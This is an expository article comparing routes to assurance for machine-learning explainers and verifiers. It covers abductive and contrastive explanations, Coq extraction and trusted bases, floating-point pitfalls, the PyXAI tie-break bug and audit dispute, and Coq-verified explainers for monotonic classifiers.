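# Formal verification versus speed in tools that explain and verify machine-learning models

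## What it means to verify the tool rather than the model

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a precise written description asks of it on every input. In machine learning, the term mostly refers to proofs about models, which show that a trained classifier, such as a neural network or a set of decision trees, has some property. Researchers usually use programs to do this, and two kinds matter here. An explainer takes a single decision, such as a declined loan, and returns the features of the applicant that account for it. A neural-network verifier takes a network and a property, and either proves that the property holds for all inputs in some region or returns an input that violates it.

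Explainers and verifiers are themselves software, often large and heavily tuned for speed, and they can be wrong. *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, a 2023 paper, notes that tools for verifying AI systems are complex and therefore error-prone. It proves the explanation algorithms for one family of classifiers correct in Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Code proved correct in this way tends to run more slowly, handle fewer kinds of model and take more labour to write.

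### Model, method and code

A bank that screens loan applications with a classifier can ask three separate questions: whether the model behaves well, for instance by ignoring the applicant's postcode; whether the explainer's method is mathematically correct, so that following it exactly would produce true explanations; and whether the explainer's code implements that method. A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. A flawless explainer can accurately explain the decisions of a biased model, and an explainer with a correct method but a bug in its code can report that the postcode played no part in a decision when it did.

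The bank sees only what the code prints, so it can rely on the mathematics only if the code implements it correctly. Marques-Silva (2026) makes this point about his own field, logic-based explanation, in *Trustable Explainable AI*, and adds that publicly available explainers have contained bugs. Verifiers have had problems too. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe safety proofs that fail for the network as it actually runs.

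The word "certified" makes these questions easy to confuse because people use it in three senses. In the manual of the Rocq Prover (formerly Coq), a certified program is one with a machine-checked proof. Researchers who study adversarial robustness, a network's resistance to small changes in its input, call a single output certified when a tool has established that no such change alters it. In aviation and other regulated industries, certification is a decision by an authority. A verifier that has not been proved correct can certify a network's output for an image in the robustness sense, and an authority can accept a tool based on its test records without any proof.

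From here on, a *formally verified program* has a machine-checked proof that it meets a written specification. One output of a model is *certified robust* if a tool has established that no input change within a stated size alters the predicted class. *Qualification* is the acceptance of a software tool for a stated use by a regulator or under an industry standard. A *proof log* is the record that a solver writes of its own reasoning, called a "proof certificate" in some papers.

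### Specifications, proof assistants and the trusted base

A specification is the precise statement of what a program must do. Robustness gives a compact example. In the form that Cordeiro and colleagues use, a network f is robust around an input x̂ if

∀x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ,

that is, if every input within distance ε of x̂ produces an output within distance δ of f(x̂). This is a specification of the model. The specification of a verifier sits one level higher: whenever the verifier answers "proved" for a network and a property, the network has the property. A tool that meets this requirement is sound. Soundness is a modest demand in one respect, since a tool that answered "don't know" to everything would satisfy it. Users also care how often a tool reaches an answer, and how fast.

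The higher-level specification is hard to write because it has to define what a network file means. Verifiers commonly read networks in the ONNX format and properties in the VNN-LIB language. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that VNN-LIB has no formally defined syntax or semantics, and that the ONNX documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence: it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". They conclude that nobody can prove the soundness of a tool that reads VNN-LIB as it stands. The one-line robustness formula above also becomes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a small image classifier, and a mistake in those lines would make a sound verifier prove the wrong property.

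People write proofs about programs in a proof assistant, such as Coq, Lean or Isabelle. The user states definitions, programs and theorems, and may use automation to find the proofs. A comparatively small kernel checks every finished proof, so a bug in the automation does no harm, though a bug in the kernel might. A talk abstract at SPLASH (2022), a programming-languages conference, put Coq's kernel at 18,000 lines. Sozeau, Forster and colleagues (2024) report in *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* that, on average, one critical bug a year has been found in Coq.

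Lean's developers repaired two kernel bugs within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin, working with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which any theorem follows (Lean 2026, release notes for 22 July). On 28 July the developers fixed another route to the same result, which Ramana Kumar had found. Both exploits needed a deliberately malicious program, so they are a concern for anyone who accepts proofs from strangers, but much less of one for a team that proves its own explainer correct in good faith.

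A proved program starts inside the proof assistant, where it runs slowly if at all. Extraction automatically translates it into an ordinary language such as OCaml, whose compiler then produces a fast executable. Both steps add to the guarantee's trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml* (Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau, 2024) explains that the trusted base for an extracted program contains the kernel, the extraction step and the compiler.

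Forster and colleagues shortened the list by building a new extraction pipeline and proving it correct in Coq itself. They also studied how extracted code interacts with unverified code, as it does in virtually every project. The guarantee still holds if the two exchange only plain data, but if they exchange functions, even simple interactions can produce wrong results or crash the program.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

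For an explainer, the specification is a definition of what counts as an explanation. Take a classifier κ over a set of features, with 𝔽 the set of all possible inputs, and an input v = (v₁, …, vₘ) that the classifier has assigned to the class κ(v). Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, sets out two definitions. A set X of features is a weak abductive explanation if

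∀x ∈ 𝔽: [⋀ᵢ∈X (xᵢ = vᵢ)] → κ(x) = κ(v).

In words: fix the features in X at their actual values, let all the others vary freely, and the prediction never changes. An *abductive explanation* (AXp) is a weak one that is subset-minimal, meaning that no proper subset of it would do. It answers the question "why this prediction?". A set Y of features is a weak contrastive explanation if

∃x ∈ 𝔽: [⋀ᵢ∉Y (xᵢ = vᵢ)] ∧ κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

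A *contrastive explanation* (CXp) is a subset-minimal set of features Y such that changing only the values of features in Y can produce a different class. It explains why the model did not make some other prediction.

Suppose a bank approves a loan when the applicant has a steady income (x₁ = 1) and also either owns a home (x₂ = 1) or has a guarantor (x₃ = 1), so that κ = x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃). An applicant with all three, v = (1, 1, 1), gets the loan. The full set {1, 2, 3} is always a weak AXp, but here it contains a redundant feature. The AXps are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, because income plus a home suffices with or without a guarantor, and income plus a guarantor suffices with or without a home. The CXps are {1} and {2, 3}, because the applicant would lose the loan by losing either the income or both the home and the guarantor, but not by losing only the home or only the guarantor. {2, 3} is a CXp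 even though {1} is smaller, because subset-minimal means only that no feature in the set is superfluous.

Each AXp in the example shares at least one feature with every CXp, and removing any feature from it would leave some CXp with which it shares none. By a general theorem, the AXps of a prediction are exactly the minimal sets of features that share at least one feature with every CXp, and vice versa. A person who has an explainer's complete lists of both can therefore check one against the other without reading the explainer's code.

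To find an AXp, an explainer can start with all the features and try to drop them one at a time. In the example, it first tries to drop the income, but the remaining set {2, 3} does not guarantee approval, so the income stays. It then drops the home, because {1, 3} still suffices. It cannot drop the guarantor, because {1} alone does not suffice, so it returns {1, 3}. The explainer tests each set with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. The solver checks whether any input agrees with v on the remaining features but gets another class. If there is none, the remaining features suffice.

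The loop runs three checks here, and m checks for m features, instead of testing all 2ᵐ subsets. This shortcut relies on a lemma that adding features to a weak AXp always leaves a weak AXp, so if no single feature can be removed, no larger group can be either. The lemma is part of the method, while the loop, the translation of the classifier into a formula and the solver are part of the code. The method can fail even when the code has no errors. Marques-Silva notes in the 2026 talk that the lemma does not hold for probabilistic explanations, which only have to fix the prediction with high probability. Using the same loop for them could return sets that are not minimal.

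Marques-Silva sees no observable progress since 2019 in computing plain abductive explanations (AXps) for neural networks, and researchers have turned to explanations that need to hold only within some distance of the given input. Every question in the explainer's loop is then a robustness question that a verifier answers, so a wrong verdict produces a wrong explanation.

### Four routes to assurance

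Developers who want reason to trust such a tool have four broad options, which differ in what is proved and what the user must still accept without proof.

| Route | What somebody proves | What stays in the trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the whole program | The program meets its specification on every input | The specification, the kernel, extraction, the compiler, the hardware, and any unproved code around the program |
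| Let a fast program write a proof log, and prove only the checker | The checker accepts a log only if the logged answer follows | The translation of model and question into the solver's input; the checker's specification, kernel, extraction, compiler and hardware |
| Prove the algorithm and run other code | The method gives right answers, often over exact numbers | The statement and proof of the theorem, all the running code with its libraries and arithmetic, and the match between code and algorithm |
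| Test from outside | Nothing | The whole tool on every input that the tests missed, and the test program itself |

Whole-program proof is the strongest of these, and the evidence suggests that it prevents bugs in the code it covers. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes bugs in lean-zip, a compression library whose compression and decompression code is proved correct in Lean. One bug was in the module that reads archive headers, which had no proofs, and another was in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on. The post also cites a 2011 study in which Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, with randomly generated programs. They found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. An explainer also has to read a model from a file, and the file reader could easily be the part left unverified.

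In the proof-log approach, a checker verifies the log behind each answer, so the fast program itself doesn't have to be proved correct. Cordeiro and colleagues favour this because verifiers optimised for performance are generally too complex to prove correct, while a checker can be simple. Since the guarantee applies to each answer separately, developers can rewrite the solver without changing the proof. If the solver errs, the checker rejects the log and the user gets no answer, which is better than a wrong one. It is easier to check that a property fails than that it holds, because a failure can be confirmed by running the network on the counterexample. Confirming that the property holds takes an argument that covers every input in the region, which makes both the log and its checker more complicated. An accepted log also doesn't help if the explainer mistranslated the classifier into logic,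 since the log then proves a true statement about some other model.

The reason to prove an algorithm correct but run separate code is that the tool loses no speed. The proof rules out mistakes in the mathematics, but not a misindexed array in the C++ code. If the proof assumes real-number arithmetic, it doesn't rule out rounding errors either.

Testing can refute an explainer with little computation. If the features in a claimed AXp are fixed and the others are drawn at random, a single changed prediction proves the claim false. Passing such tests confirms very little, because 50 free yes/no features have about 10¹⁵ combinations. But a test runs the real executable on the real machine, so it also covers the compiler and libraries, which a proof merely assumes are correct. Cordeiro and colleagues consider automated testing currently more effective than software verifiers for low-level neural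 network code, but stress that it cannot prove correctness.

### Why provable code is often slow

Much of the slowness comes from how a program represents its data. Coq defines its basic natural numbers as zero and repeated addition of one because that definition suits proofs by induction. *Extract*, a chapter of the textbook Software Foundations, shows that after extraction the number 7 becomes a chain of seven pointers, and comparing two numbers takes linear time because the program follows both chains until the shorter one ends. Coq's binary integers reduce this to logarithmic time. A processor compares its own integers in constant time, but those integers have a maximum value.

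The user can instruct Coq to replace mathematical integers with machine integers during extraction. The chapter shows the danger with an innocent-looking axiom that machine addition agrees with ordinary addition. The axiom lets the user prove a statement about twice the largest machine integer that is false in OCaml, where the sum overflows. According to the Rocq Prover manual, the user must make sure that no overflow occurs, and extraction does not check the replacement code at all, even for syntax errors. The replacement also does not fix a slow algorithm, so Coq's standard multiplication of natural numbers still takes quadratic time.

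Extracted code need not be slow. With machine integers as keys, the chapter's extracted search tree inserted and looked up a million random integers in 0.49 seconds on a 2.9 GHz Intel processor. It took 0.39 seconds for 20,000 consecutive integers, compared with 0.003 seconds for 20,000 random ones, because consecutive keys turn the tree into one long branch. A proof that lookups return the right values applies equally to both cases, since it does not cover running time.

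Lists and arrays present a similar choice. The functional programs that people verify in Coq tend to use immutable lists, which never change after creation, so a fact proved about a list stays true for the rest of the program. But reading the thousandth element means stepping through the 999 before it, and changing that element means copying all of them. An array allows both operations in one step, but it changes in place, so the proof must account for every other part of the program that might use the same memory.

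Fractions are where numerical tools feel the cost most. Exact fractions obey the laws of arithmetic, so a proof can use those laws freely. They also grow: the exact product of two 53-bit numbers can need 106 bits, and every further layer of a network multiplies in another weight. Floating-point numbers have a fixed size, which makes them fast, and the processor rounds each result to fit. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 10¹⁶ lie 2 apart. The sum 10¹⁶ + 1 falls exactly between two of them and rounds back to 10¹⁶. Therefore

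(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, whereas (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1.

Exact arithmetic gives 1 in either order. A proof about real numbers may therefore reorder a sum without saying so, but a proof that does this does not apply to the floating-point program.

The same effect largely rules out parallel hardware. A graphics processor (GPU) adds thousands of products at once, and the order of the additions can vary between runs and between machines. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that verifying a floating-point network requires knowing the order of all its operations, which the ONNX format does not record. Some runtimes also choose between several convolution algorithms during execution. A proof would have to cover every order the hardware might use, unless the tool fixed one order and gave up some speed. Coq's extraction doesn't help, because it produces OCaml, Haskell or Scheme, not GPU code. Converting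 a network to 8-bit integers can ease the problem, because integer addition gives the same result in any order if nothing overflows, but it requires different verification methods from those that mainstream verifiers use.

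## PyXAI: a fast explanation library tested from outside

PyXAI is a Python library that explains the predictions of tree-based models. Its developers, at the University of Artois and the French research agency CNRS, ship it with unit tests rather than a proof of correctness. *PyXAI*, a 2024 conference paper by Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, lists three kinds of model that the library covers: single decision trees; random forests, in which many trees vote; and boosted trees, in which each tree adds a number to a class's score. Users can import models from the common machine-learning libraries scikit-learn, XGBoost and LightGBM.

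On PyXAI's home page, the developers call its explanations "correct", meaning that the explanations reflect the model's exact behaviour. They contrast this with SHAP and LIME, two popular explainers that treat the model as a black box and offer no guarantees. They describe a failure as two inputs that share an explanation but receive different predictions. The library is also intended for high-risk uses, where such a failure would matter most.

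### From trees to Boolean conditions

Each branching point in a tree tests a condition, such as whether income exceeds 30. PyXAI treats every such condition as a true/false variable and reasons about those variables, not about the original features. Audemard (2026), in *PyXAI*, a set of slides from a talk in Nagoya, shows how this works for a random forest of m trees and two classes. He translates each tree Tᵢ into logical clauses and adds a variable yᵢ, which can be true only if Tᵢ votes for class 1. The constraint

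Σ yᵢ > m/2

then requires a majority, and any input that satisfies the whole formula belongs to class 1.

Explaining a class-1 prediction requires the opposite formula, in which yᵢ can be true only if Tᵢ votes for class 0, and more than m/2 of these variables must again be true. If fixing some of the input's conditions makes this formula unsatisfiable, those conditions guarantee the prediction. A subset-minimal set of conditions that guarantees the prediction is a *sufficient reason* in PyXAI's terminology, which is an abductive explanation (AXp) stated over conditions.

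The formulas get large. In the random-forest version of PyXAI's tutorial *Contrastive Reasons*, the developers train 100 trees to tell handwritten fours from nines. The images have 784 features, but the trees contain 29,013 different conditions. Finding a sufficient reason for a random forest is computationally hard in general, so PyXAI also offers a kind that can be computed in polynomial time, the *majoritary reason*. The algorithm tries dropping conditions one at a time and checks each tree separately. It leaves a condition out if the remaining conditions still force more than half of the trees to vote for the predicted class.

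The majoritary algorithm is fast but can return longer explanations than necessary, as a three-tree example in Audemard's slides shows. The input is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the forest predicts class 1. Fixing x₁ = 1 and x₄ = 1 is enough to guarantee that prediction. The second tree then always votes 1, the first votes 0 only if x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, and the third votes 0 only if x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, so at most one tree can vote 0 at a time. The majoritary algorithm checks each tree separately, so it finds that the first and the third could each vote 0 but not that they can't both do so. It therefore returns x₁, x₃ and x₄, which also guarantees class 1.

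Time limits can also make an explanation redundant. In the tutorial on fours and nines, the search for a contrastive explanation stops after ten seconds and returns more than 50 conditions, with a message that the result is an approximation. A redundant explanation from PyXAI is therefore not necessarily a bug. To decide whether it is, a tester has to know which kind of explanation the user requested and whether the search finished.

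### The audit and the tie-break bug

In November 2025 Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva published *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, an audit of PyXAI. PyXAI's developers replied on their website with *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*. By their account, the audit distinguishes abductive explanations that don't guarantee the prediction from those that do but include a superfluous feature. It also counts contrastive explanations (CXps) with superfluous features.

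The first kind of error is the serious one because it breaks the promise on the home page. A tester can also detect it fairly easily without reading PyXAI's code. The tester needs one solver query to check whether the listed features suffice, and one more per feature to check whether that feature is superfluous. But the tester also needs an independent translation of the forest into logic, which could have its own bugs.

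The developers accepted that a bug made some explanations fail in this way. PyXAI mishandled ties in random forests with two classes. *Random Forest Explanations* defines the forest's prediction as class 1 if more than half of the trees vote 1, and class 0 otherwise, including in a tie. In their reply, the developers said only that the code did not implement this rule properly. Audemard's slides suggest that this mistake is easy to make, because they require "more than m/2" votes for class 1 and also for class 0. This works for his example of three trees, but with an even number of trees, the formula for class 0 should require *at least* m/2 votes so that it includes ties.

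Consider a forest of two trees, where the first votes 1 when x₁ = 1 and the second votes 1 when x₂ = 1. Under the documented rule, the forest predicts class 1 only if both trees vote 1, so the AXp for the input (1, 1) is {1, 2}. To test whether the second feature can be dropped, an explainer with the faulty formula searches for an input with x₁ = 1 for which *more than one* tree votes 0. It finds none and reports that x₁ = 1 suffices, but the input (1, 0) produces a tie and gets class 0. The same formula also makes contrastive explanations wrong: it would tell the user to change both features, when changing either one is enough.

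It is less clear how often this matters. The developers conclude from the audit's figures that such cases are not very frequent, and they expect even fewer with more trees. That seems plausible, since an exact tie is rarer among 100 votes than among 10. But an explainer drops conditions until it can drop no more, which tends to leave a set that only just secures the majority, and mishandling a tie causes harm when the majority is that narrow. An odd number of trees would have avoided the problem, but the forest in the developers' own tutorial has 100.

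PyXAI's developers fixed the rule in commit e02012d, and the *Release Notes* list the fix under version 1.1.1. The commit also adds three scripts that rebuild the audit's example models, so anyone can rerun the cases that exposed the dispute, including the two that the developers do not consider library errors.

### Values or conditions

The developers rejected most of the other findings, especially the many complaints about superfluous features. They argue mainly that the auditors tested PyXAI against a definition it was never meant to satisfy. The audit's AXps and CXps fix the actual values of some features, whereas PyXAI fixes some of the *conditions* that the input satisfies.

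Their example has a numerical feature A and a yes/no feature B. The forest predicts the positive class exactly when

((A > 5) ∧ ¬(A > 30)) ∨ ((A > 5) ∧ ¬B),

and the input is (25, 0), that is, A = 25 and B false. With A fixed at 25, the first bracket is true whatever B is, so {A} is sufficient. Fixing B alone is not, since A could be 3. The audit's definition therefore yields a single AXp, {A}, which tells the user that A = 25 was enough.

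PyXAI works with three facts about the input: A > 5, not A > 30, and not B. The class rule is true when A > 5 and at least one of the other two facts hold. It has the same logical form as the bank's rule in the previous section, which required an applicant to have an income and either a home or a guarantor. Like that rule, it has two minimal explanations, "A > 5 and not A > 30" and "A > 5 and not B".

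| Explanation of (25, 0) | Conditions (PyXAI) | Feature values (audit) |
|---|---|---|
| A > 5 and not A > 30 | Minimal abductive explanation | Mentions only A, so it agrees with the AXp {A} |
| A > 5 and not B | Minimal abductive explanation | {A, B}: sufficient, but B is superfluous |
| A = 25 | Unavailable, because the rule has no such condition | The only AXp |
| Lower A to 5 or less | Minimal contrastive explanation | Changes only A, so it agrees with the CXp {A} |
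| Raise A above 30 and make B true | Minimal contrastive explanation | {A, B}: changes the class, but B is superfluous |

Everything in the table is true of the model. "A > 5 and not B" guarantees the positive class for every input it describes. It covers (40, 0), which the explanation A = 25 does not, but misses (25, 1), which A = 25 covers. Neither explanation is more general, so neither makes the other redundant. B becomes superfluous only when "A > 5" is reduced to the name of feature A and the auditors read that name as A = 25. Both sides can apply their own definition correctly and still disagree about whether PyXAI's output is minimal.

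Conditions are preferable for practical reasons. In the developers' example, the model decides whether a patient may receive a medication, with A as age and B as a vaccination. A doctor who reads "older than 5" can see that the model would give the drug to a child, and can object, whereas "age 25" would not reveal the problem. Conditions help even more with contrastive explanations, because from the CXp {A} a user learns that changing A could alter the outcome, but not which values would do so. Changing it from 25 to 26, for example, would not.

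The audit's definition has an advantage that the reply does not discuss. It depends only on which class each input gets, so two forests that always make the same predictions have the same AXps. PyXAI's explanations also depend on which thresholds the trees contain. If some tree also tested A > 10 without affecting any prediction, "A > 10 and not A > 30" would become another, needlessly narrow, minimal explanation. Feature values are the more convenient standard for a tester who wants to compare two explainers or check one without knowing its internals.

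The auditors don't regard their definition as the only legitimate one either. In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva notes that explanations can use relations other than "=", and he credits a 2021 paper by the same four auditors with doing so first. The developers make a similar point by citing the auditors' own papers on more general explanations. This weakens any claim that PyXAI's definition is illegitimate, but it doesn't show that the auditors were wrong to report that PyXAI's output fails the definition they stated.

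### The domain theory

The developers' other objection concerns what they call the domain theory, a set of rules about how conditions relate. If A > 5 and A > 30 are separate true/false variables, a solver can set A > 30 to true and A > 5 to false, which is impossible for any number. A rule that A > 30 implies A > 5 prevents this. Without such rules, the solver can use inputs that cannot exist, which affects the two kinds of explanation differently.

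An abductive explanation (AXp) has to hold for every input that fits it, so allowing impossible inputs can only make it longer. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) gives a boosted-tree model of iris flowers whose published weights show the effect. A flower with petals 1.4 cm long gets a score of 0.7228 for the species setosa. As long as its petal length stays at that value, no other species can score more than 0.6413, so petal length alone is an AXp. The condition "petal length below 2.45" also suffices. But a solver without the domain theory can allow an impossible flower whose petal length is both below 2.45 and at least 4.75. The two trees for virginica can then add up to 0.4228 + 0.3017 = 0.7245, which narrowly beats setosa. The explainer would have to add another condition, such as "petal width below 1.7", just to exclude that flower.

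A contrastive explanation needs only one input with a different class, so it can be false if the solver picks an impossible input. PyXAI's documentation gives the example of a change that would require a value to be both at least 30 and below 20. According to the reply, two of the audit's examples of wrong contrastive explanations disappear when the theory is on. For the random forest, the audit reported that PyXAI wrongly named feature x₁, with the threshold 6.5, as a contrastive explanation. With the theory on, PyXAI names feature x₇, with the threshold 0.411, which the developers say is correct.

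This defence is weaker than the one about definitions. The theory is off unless the user declares, in a parameter called `features_type`, which features are numerical, categorical or binary. PyXAI's developers write in the boosted-tree edition of *Contrastive Reasons* that it is "better to activate the theory" for these explanations. Yet their random-forest tutorial computes a contrastive explanation on real data without the theory, and so does the sample code in the 2024 paper by Audemard and colleagues. The developers call the impossible results "incorrect explanations" in their documentation. A user who copied the sample code could get one from a library advertised as correct. For that user, the auditors found a real fault, whether it lies in the code or in the default setting.

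The auditors' later work does not resolve the disagreement. Marques-Silva's talk cites the audit but does not mention the reply. Izza and colleagues, who include all four auditors, continue to use the definitions over feature values.

### What a proof would have caught

Trying to prove PyXAI's random-forest explainer correct in a proof assistant, as the next section describes for other explainers, would have exposed the tie-break error if the specification defined the forest's prediction by the documented voting rule. The developers would have had to show that the formula for class 0 matches exactly the inputs that the rule puts in class 0. Because the formula uses "more than m/2", the proof would have failed for every even m. If the specification covered only the loop that drops conditions and assumed that the formula was right, the proof would have succeeded despite the error.

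A specification with a vague voting rule would not have helped either. Izza and colleagues define the prediction of a tree ensemble as the class with the largest total weight, which leaves ties unresolved. They also describe scikit-learn's forests as using weighted votes, while PyXAI's documentation describes one vote per tree. The two rules may disagree unless every vote has equal weight. A specification has to match the software that makes the predictions, because a proof about majority voting would not reveal that the bank's forest weights its votes.

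PyXAI has already had a mismatch of this kind with XGBoost. Every XGBoost model adds a number called the base score to its trees' output before making a prediction. Recent XGBoost releases changed how they store this number, and PyXAI produced wrong predictions and explanations with XGBoost versions after 1.7.3 until its developers corrected the import in PyXAI 2.0.0. A proof about the imported model would still have been valid, even though that model didn't match the original. Comparing PyXAI's predictions with XGBoost's on a few hundred inputs could have exposed the fault with little effort.

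A proof cannot settle which definition of an explanation to use. One team could prove an explainer correct for explanations made of feature values, and another could prove one correct for explanations made of conditions. Given the input (25, 0), the first explainer would return A = 25 and the second could return "A > 5 and not B", and the doctor would still have to choose which kind of answer to ask for.

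## Explainers proved correct in Coq

In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, Aurélie Hurault and Joao Marques-Silva took the opposite route from PyXAI's developers by first proving explanation algorithms correct in Coq and then extracting a working program from the proofs. Their explainer uses the auditors' definitions, so it returns sets of features and holds each one at its actual value. It handles monotonic classifiers, which allow a very short algorithm, and a somewhat larger family of classifiers, but not random forests in general.

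A classifier is monotonic if raising the value of a feature never lowers the class. For any inputs a and b,

a ≤ b ⟹ κ(a) ≼ κ(b),

where a ≤ b means that no feature has a larger value in a than in b, and ≼ ranks the classes from lowest to highest. Many scoring rules ought to behave this way. A student shouldn't get a worse grade for a better exam, and an applicant shouldn't become a worse risk by earning more. A feature that counts against the applicant, such as debt, fits the definition once its sign is reversed. The algorithm also needs to know the smallest and largest value that each feature can take.

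### Two predictions in place of a solver

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues published the algorithm in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021). It tries to drop features one at a time, as in the loan example at the start, but it doesn't need a SAT solver to test whether the remaining features suffice. If two inputs L and U, with L ≤ U, get the same class, then any input between them gets that class too, because its class can be no lower than L's and no higher than U's. Two predictions are therefore enough to check every input in between.

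To explain the prediction for an input v, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Set both L and U to v.
2. Free the next feature: give it its smallest possible value in L and its largest in U.
3. Run the classifier on L and on U. If the classes agree, drop the feature from the explanation and leave it free. If they differ, put the feature back to its value in v in both inputs and keep it in the explanation.
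4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had its turn.

Marques-Silva and his co-authors illustrate this with student grades. A student has marks from 0 to 10 for a quiz (Q), an exam (X), homework (H) and an optional research project (R), and the final score is

S = max(0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H, R).

A score of at least 9 earns an A, at least 7 a B, at least 5 a C, at least 4 a D and at least 2 an E. Anything lower earns an F. A student with marks (10, 10, 5, 0) scores 9.5 and gets an A. The algorithm explains that grade in four rounds.

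| Feature freed | Lower input L | Score and grade | Upper input U | Score and grade | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | (0, 10, 5, 0) | 6.5, C | (10, 10, 5, 0) | 9.5, A | Keep |
| Exam | (10, 0, 5, 0) | 3.5, E | (10, 10, 5, 0) | 9.5, A | Keep |
| Homework | (10, 10, 0, 0) | 9, A | (10, 10, 10, 0) | 10, A | Drop |
| Project | (10, 10, 0, 0) | 9, A | (10, 10, 10, 10) | 10, A | Drop |

The abductive explanation (AXp) is {quiz, exam}, because a student with 10 in both gets an A whatever the other marks are. The algorithm calls the classifier twice per feature, so eight times here. A program that stored its earlier predictions would need only six calls. Checking by brute force that the quiz and exam marks suffice would take 121 predictions, even if homework and project marks were limited to whole numbers.

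When a prediction has several AXps, the order of the features can change which one the algorithm returns. A student with (10, 10, 5, 10) would get an A for the project alone. If the algorithm starts with the quiz, it drops everything except the project. If it starts with the project and works backwards, it drops the project and returns {quiz, exam}.

The result is sufficient because, at the end, L and U span the whole range of every dropped feature and both equal v on every kept feature. Any input that agrees with v on the kept features therefore lies between L and U. The algorithm finishes every round with L and U in the same class, so this input gets the same class as v.

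The explanation is also minimal. The algorithm kept the exam because the lower input (10, 0, 5, 0) got an E. That input differs from the student's marks only in the exam, so no set that leaves out the exam can guarantee an A. In later rounds, the input that forces the algorithm to keep a feature may also differ from v in features that it dropped earlier. The final explanation doesn't fix those features either, so the same input shows that the explanation would fail without the kept feature.

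A similar algorithm works in the opposite direction to find a contrastive explanation (CXp). It starts with every feature free, so L is (0, 0, 0, 0), which gets an F, and U is (10, 10, 10, 10), which gets an A. It then fixes one feature at a time to the student's mark. The grades still differ after it fixes the quiz (E and A), so the quiz stays fixed. Fixing the exam as well makes both grades an A, so the algorithm frees the exam again. Homework and the project can stay fixed. The result is {exam}, because a low enough exam mark alone would have kept the student from getting an A. This algorithm also takes eight predictions.

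### What the Coq proof adds

Hurault and Marques-Silva proved these algorithms correct in Coq. The mathematics isn't deep, and the 2021 paper covers much of it in a few lines. The proof is useful mainly because it applies to the program text from which Coq extracts the code. If a programmer restored a feature in L but forgot to restore it in U, the algorithm on paper would still be correct, but the programmer could not complete the Coq proof.

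They also proved that the algorithms work for a larger family, which they call *stable* classifiers. The extension seems possible because the argument for sufficiency uses monotonicity only to conclude that an input between L and U shares their class, and some classifiers have this property without being monotonic. For example, a classifier that sorts water by temperature into ice, liquid and steam has the property even if steam is ranked below ice, but it is monotonic only if the classes are ranked from coldest to hottest.

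Finally, they extracted code from the proofs and used it to compute explanations. They report that their experiments show the approach scales. That is plausible for this algorithm, given which steps take up most of an unverified implementation's running time.

### Why slow code costs little here

Marques-Silva and colleagues tested MonoXP, the unverified implementation, on two slow classifiers, using a laptop. The first is a neural network that predicts cars' fuel consumption and is made monotonic by the tool COMET. The second is an ensemble of trees that the tool monoboost trained on diabetes data. MonoXP listed every AXp and CXp of each prediction, which also requires a SAT solver. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

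| Average per prediction | Fuel data, COMET | Diabetes data, monoboost |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations found | 2.35 | 9.09 |
| Total time | 105.92 s | 16.360 s |
| Time inside the classifier | 105.90 s | 16.285 s |
| Time left for MonoXP and its solver | 0.02 s | 0.075 s |
| Total if that remainder took 100 times as long | about 108 s | about 24 s |

A verified explainer could be ten times slower than MonoXP at everything except prediction and still add less than 5% to either total. Even immutable lists, which make much Coq code slow, would add little time. Explaining the prediction for an image with 784 pixels requires 1,568 further predictions. Copying both lists at every change would copy at most about 2.5 million list cells, which takes a modern processor well under a second.

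The margin shrinks when the classifier is fast. On bankruptcy data with a single decision tree, MonoXP found an AXp in 0.009 seconds on average, with 24 predictions. A program 100 times slower would still answer in under a second, and a loan officer with one applicant would hardly notice the delay. But if a bank wanted to explain a million decisions overnight, the job would grow from two and a half hours to more than ten days on one machine.

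The same experiments show that a guarantee doesn't always make an explainer slower. Marques-Silva and his co-authors compared MonoXP with Anchor, a popular heuristic explainer that estimates from many predictions which features matter. Anchor made 1,217 calls to the bankruptcy classifier per explanation and took 0.11 seconds, about twelve times as long as MonoXP. On the diabetes data it made 2,967 calls, compared with MonoXP's 16, and took 11.2 seconds instead of 1.8. Anchor's explanations were also wrong for 64.1% of the bankruptcy cases and 18.8% of the diabetes cases, meaning that some input matched the explanation but got a different class. MonoXP is faster because it exploits monotonicity, which a tool for arbitrary classifiers, such as Anchor, can't rely on. A verified version of MonoXP would have the same advantage.

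### What the user still has to trust

The guarantee depends first on the classifier being monotonic, or at least stable. Suppose an insurer's model rates drivers as high-risk if they are under 25 or over 75, and the permitted ages run from 18 to 90. To explain the rating of a 20-year-old, the algorithm lets age vary by comparing an 18-year-old with a 90-year-old. Both are rated high-risk, so it drops age from the explanation, although a 45-year-old would have got a better rating. The argument for minimality doesn't use monotonicity, so every feature in the explanation is still indispensable to it, even though the explanation may leave out a feature it needs.

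Monotonic training data doesn't guarantee a monotonic classifier. A learning method that enforces monotonicity can guarantee one, provided its code is correct. Otherwise someone has to verify that the classifier is monotonic, possibly with a tool that nobody has proved correct.

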